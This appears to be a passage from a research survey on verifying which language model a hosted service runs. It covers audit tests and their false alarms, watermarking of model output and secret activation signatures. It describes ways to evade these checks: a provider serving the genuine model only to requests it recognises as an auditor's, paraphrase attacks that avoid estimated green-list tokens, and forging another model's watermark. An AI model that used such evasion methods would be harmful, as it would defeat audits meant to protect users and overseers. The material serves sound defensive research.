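Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CertClaim* that false alarms are common when an honest provider changes a setting. They ran one model, Qwen3.5-27B, as a coding assistant in nine legitimate configurations, which varied settings such as whether reasoning was on and what standing instructions the model had. KBF, one of six existing tests, gave false alarms in 67.5% of the checks when the model used its preset for reasoning. Three of the other five gave a false alarm every time the provider had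 switched reasoning off.

These tests check whether the answers match those of the model in one reference configuration. An honest service that uses other settings fails because its answers do differ, and more data make the test more likely to detect the difference. When Lu and colleagues quadrupled the number of tasks, the false-alarm rate of such a comparison rose from 23.7% to 37.0% on average. Ignoring small differences doesn't solve the problem, because some legitimate settings changed the assistant's behaviour more than swapping in a slightly altered copy of the model did.

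Lu and colleagues' solution is to list the permitted configurations, compare the service with each, and accuse the provider only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the false alarm rate from 68.6% to 1.4% with the same measurements. Across all their experiments, the method's average AUROC for detecting substitutes was above 0.99, while no earlier method averaged more than 0.77. Lu and colleagues were comparing earlier methods with their own, but the drop in false alarms can't come from choosing weak rivals, because they changed only what they compared the measurements with.

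The method depends on a complete list of the configurations that honest providers use. If one is missing, the auditor may wrongly accuse an honest provider that uses it. Lu and colleagues report that their test still works when a provider sends only some sessions to a substitute model, but a provider who can recognize the auditor's requests could use the genuine model for only those requests.

Stronger guarantees need the provider's cooperation. Special hardware can certify which program is running, and cryptographic methods can prove that a particular model performed a calculation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes auditing based on such proofs. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes giving a trusted auditor secret material for checking the summaries that a service shows of its model's reasoning. These arrangements suit a provider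 that wants to prove its honesty, but a shadow reseller has little reason to agree to them.

### Watermarks

A provider can also mark the text as the model writes it. In a common type of watermark, the software divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest, and makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Someone with the key can reconstruct the list and count. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of *n* tokens should contain about *n*/2 green ones, and the test computes

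*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4),

where *g* is the number found. With 130 green tokens out of 200, *z* is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. A paraphraser that replaces enough of them to leave 112 reduces *z* to 1.7. Chance alone would produce that in about one text in 22, so the watermark would no longer be convincing.

Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, tested two watermarks designed to survive paraphrasing. One uses the same green list throughout, while the other chooses the list based on the meaning of the preceding text. They paraphrased marked texts with DIPPER at two strengths. The table shows how many marked texts the tests detected while flagging 1% of human texts.

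| Treatment | Fixed list | List based on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 93.3% |
| DIPPER, mild | 88.7% | 45.5% |
| DIPPER, strong | 62.8% | 24.0% |
| DIPPER, mild, avoiding estimated green tokens | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| DIPPER, strong, avoiding estimated green tokens | 0.2% | 3.8% |

The attacker in the last two rows didn't have the key. Rastogi and Pruthi estimated the green list by finding tokens that were more common in the model's output than in human writing, and 200,000 tokens of output were enough. Most of the rewritten texts kept their meaning, by their measure. With the fixed list, texts rewritten by the strongest attack looked watermarked less often than human texts did.

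A third watermark, also based on meaning, was considerably more robust, so the result doesn't apply to every design. But it matches tests of attribution by style, in which a defence looked strong against an ordinary paraphraser and much weaker against someone who had studied it. An attacker who knows the green list could also favour its tokens to make another model's text appear to carry the watermark.

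Watermarking requires the provider to alter how its model picks words, protect the key and offer a way to check texts. It can't identify a model whose provider doesn't use it, and people who run an open model themselves can usually leave out the marking step.

### Signatures in a model's internal activity

*LLM Self-Recognition*, published in June 2026, puts the mark deeper. As a model writes, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers added a secret list *v* to these numbers near the middle of the network, at every step:

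*A* → *A* + 5*v*.

Only 0.3% of the entries in *v* were nonzero. Using *v* slightly changes which words the model picks, without favouring a fixed set of them. To check a text, the provider runs it through the model without *v* and trains a small classifier to recognize the trace of *v* in the model's internal activity.

In the main test, the classifier had to tell apart two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own secret list. Its accuracy was 99.1% on the original texts and 89.3% after the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote them, compared with 50% for guessing. The signature survived in most texts, but the error rate rose from about one in 110 to about one in nine. More copies made the task harder even without paraphrasing.

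Only somebody with access to the model's internal activity can add the signature or check for it, so an outside investigator would need the provider's help unless the model is open. Marking takes little computing time, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test, in relative terms, by up to 2% for the Llama models and about 6% for a Mistral model. The method has been shown to distinguish marked copies of one model, which might help a provider trace a leak to a particular customer's version. It doesn't identify which company's model wrote an unmarked text.

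The signature must stay secret, like a watermark's key, because anyone who learned *v* and where to add it could produce texts with someone else's signature. The researchers suggest changing *v* during generation to make it harder to discover, but they left that and attacks such as repeated translation for later work.
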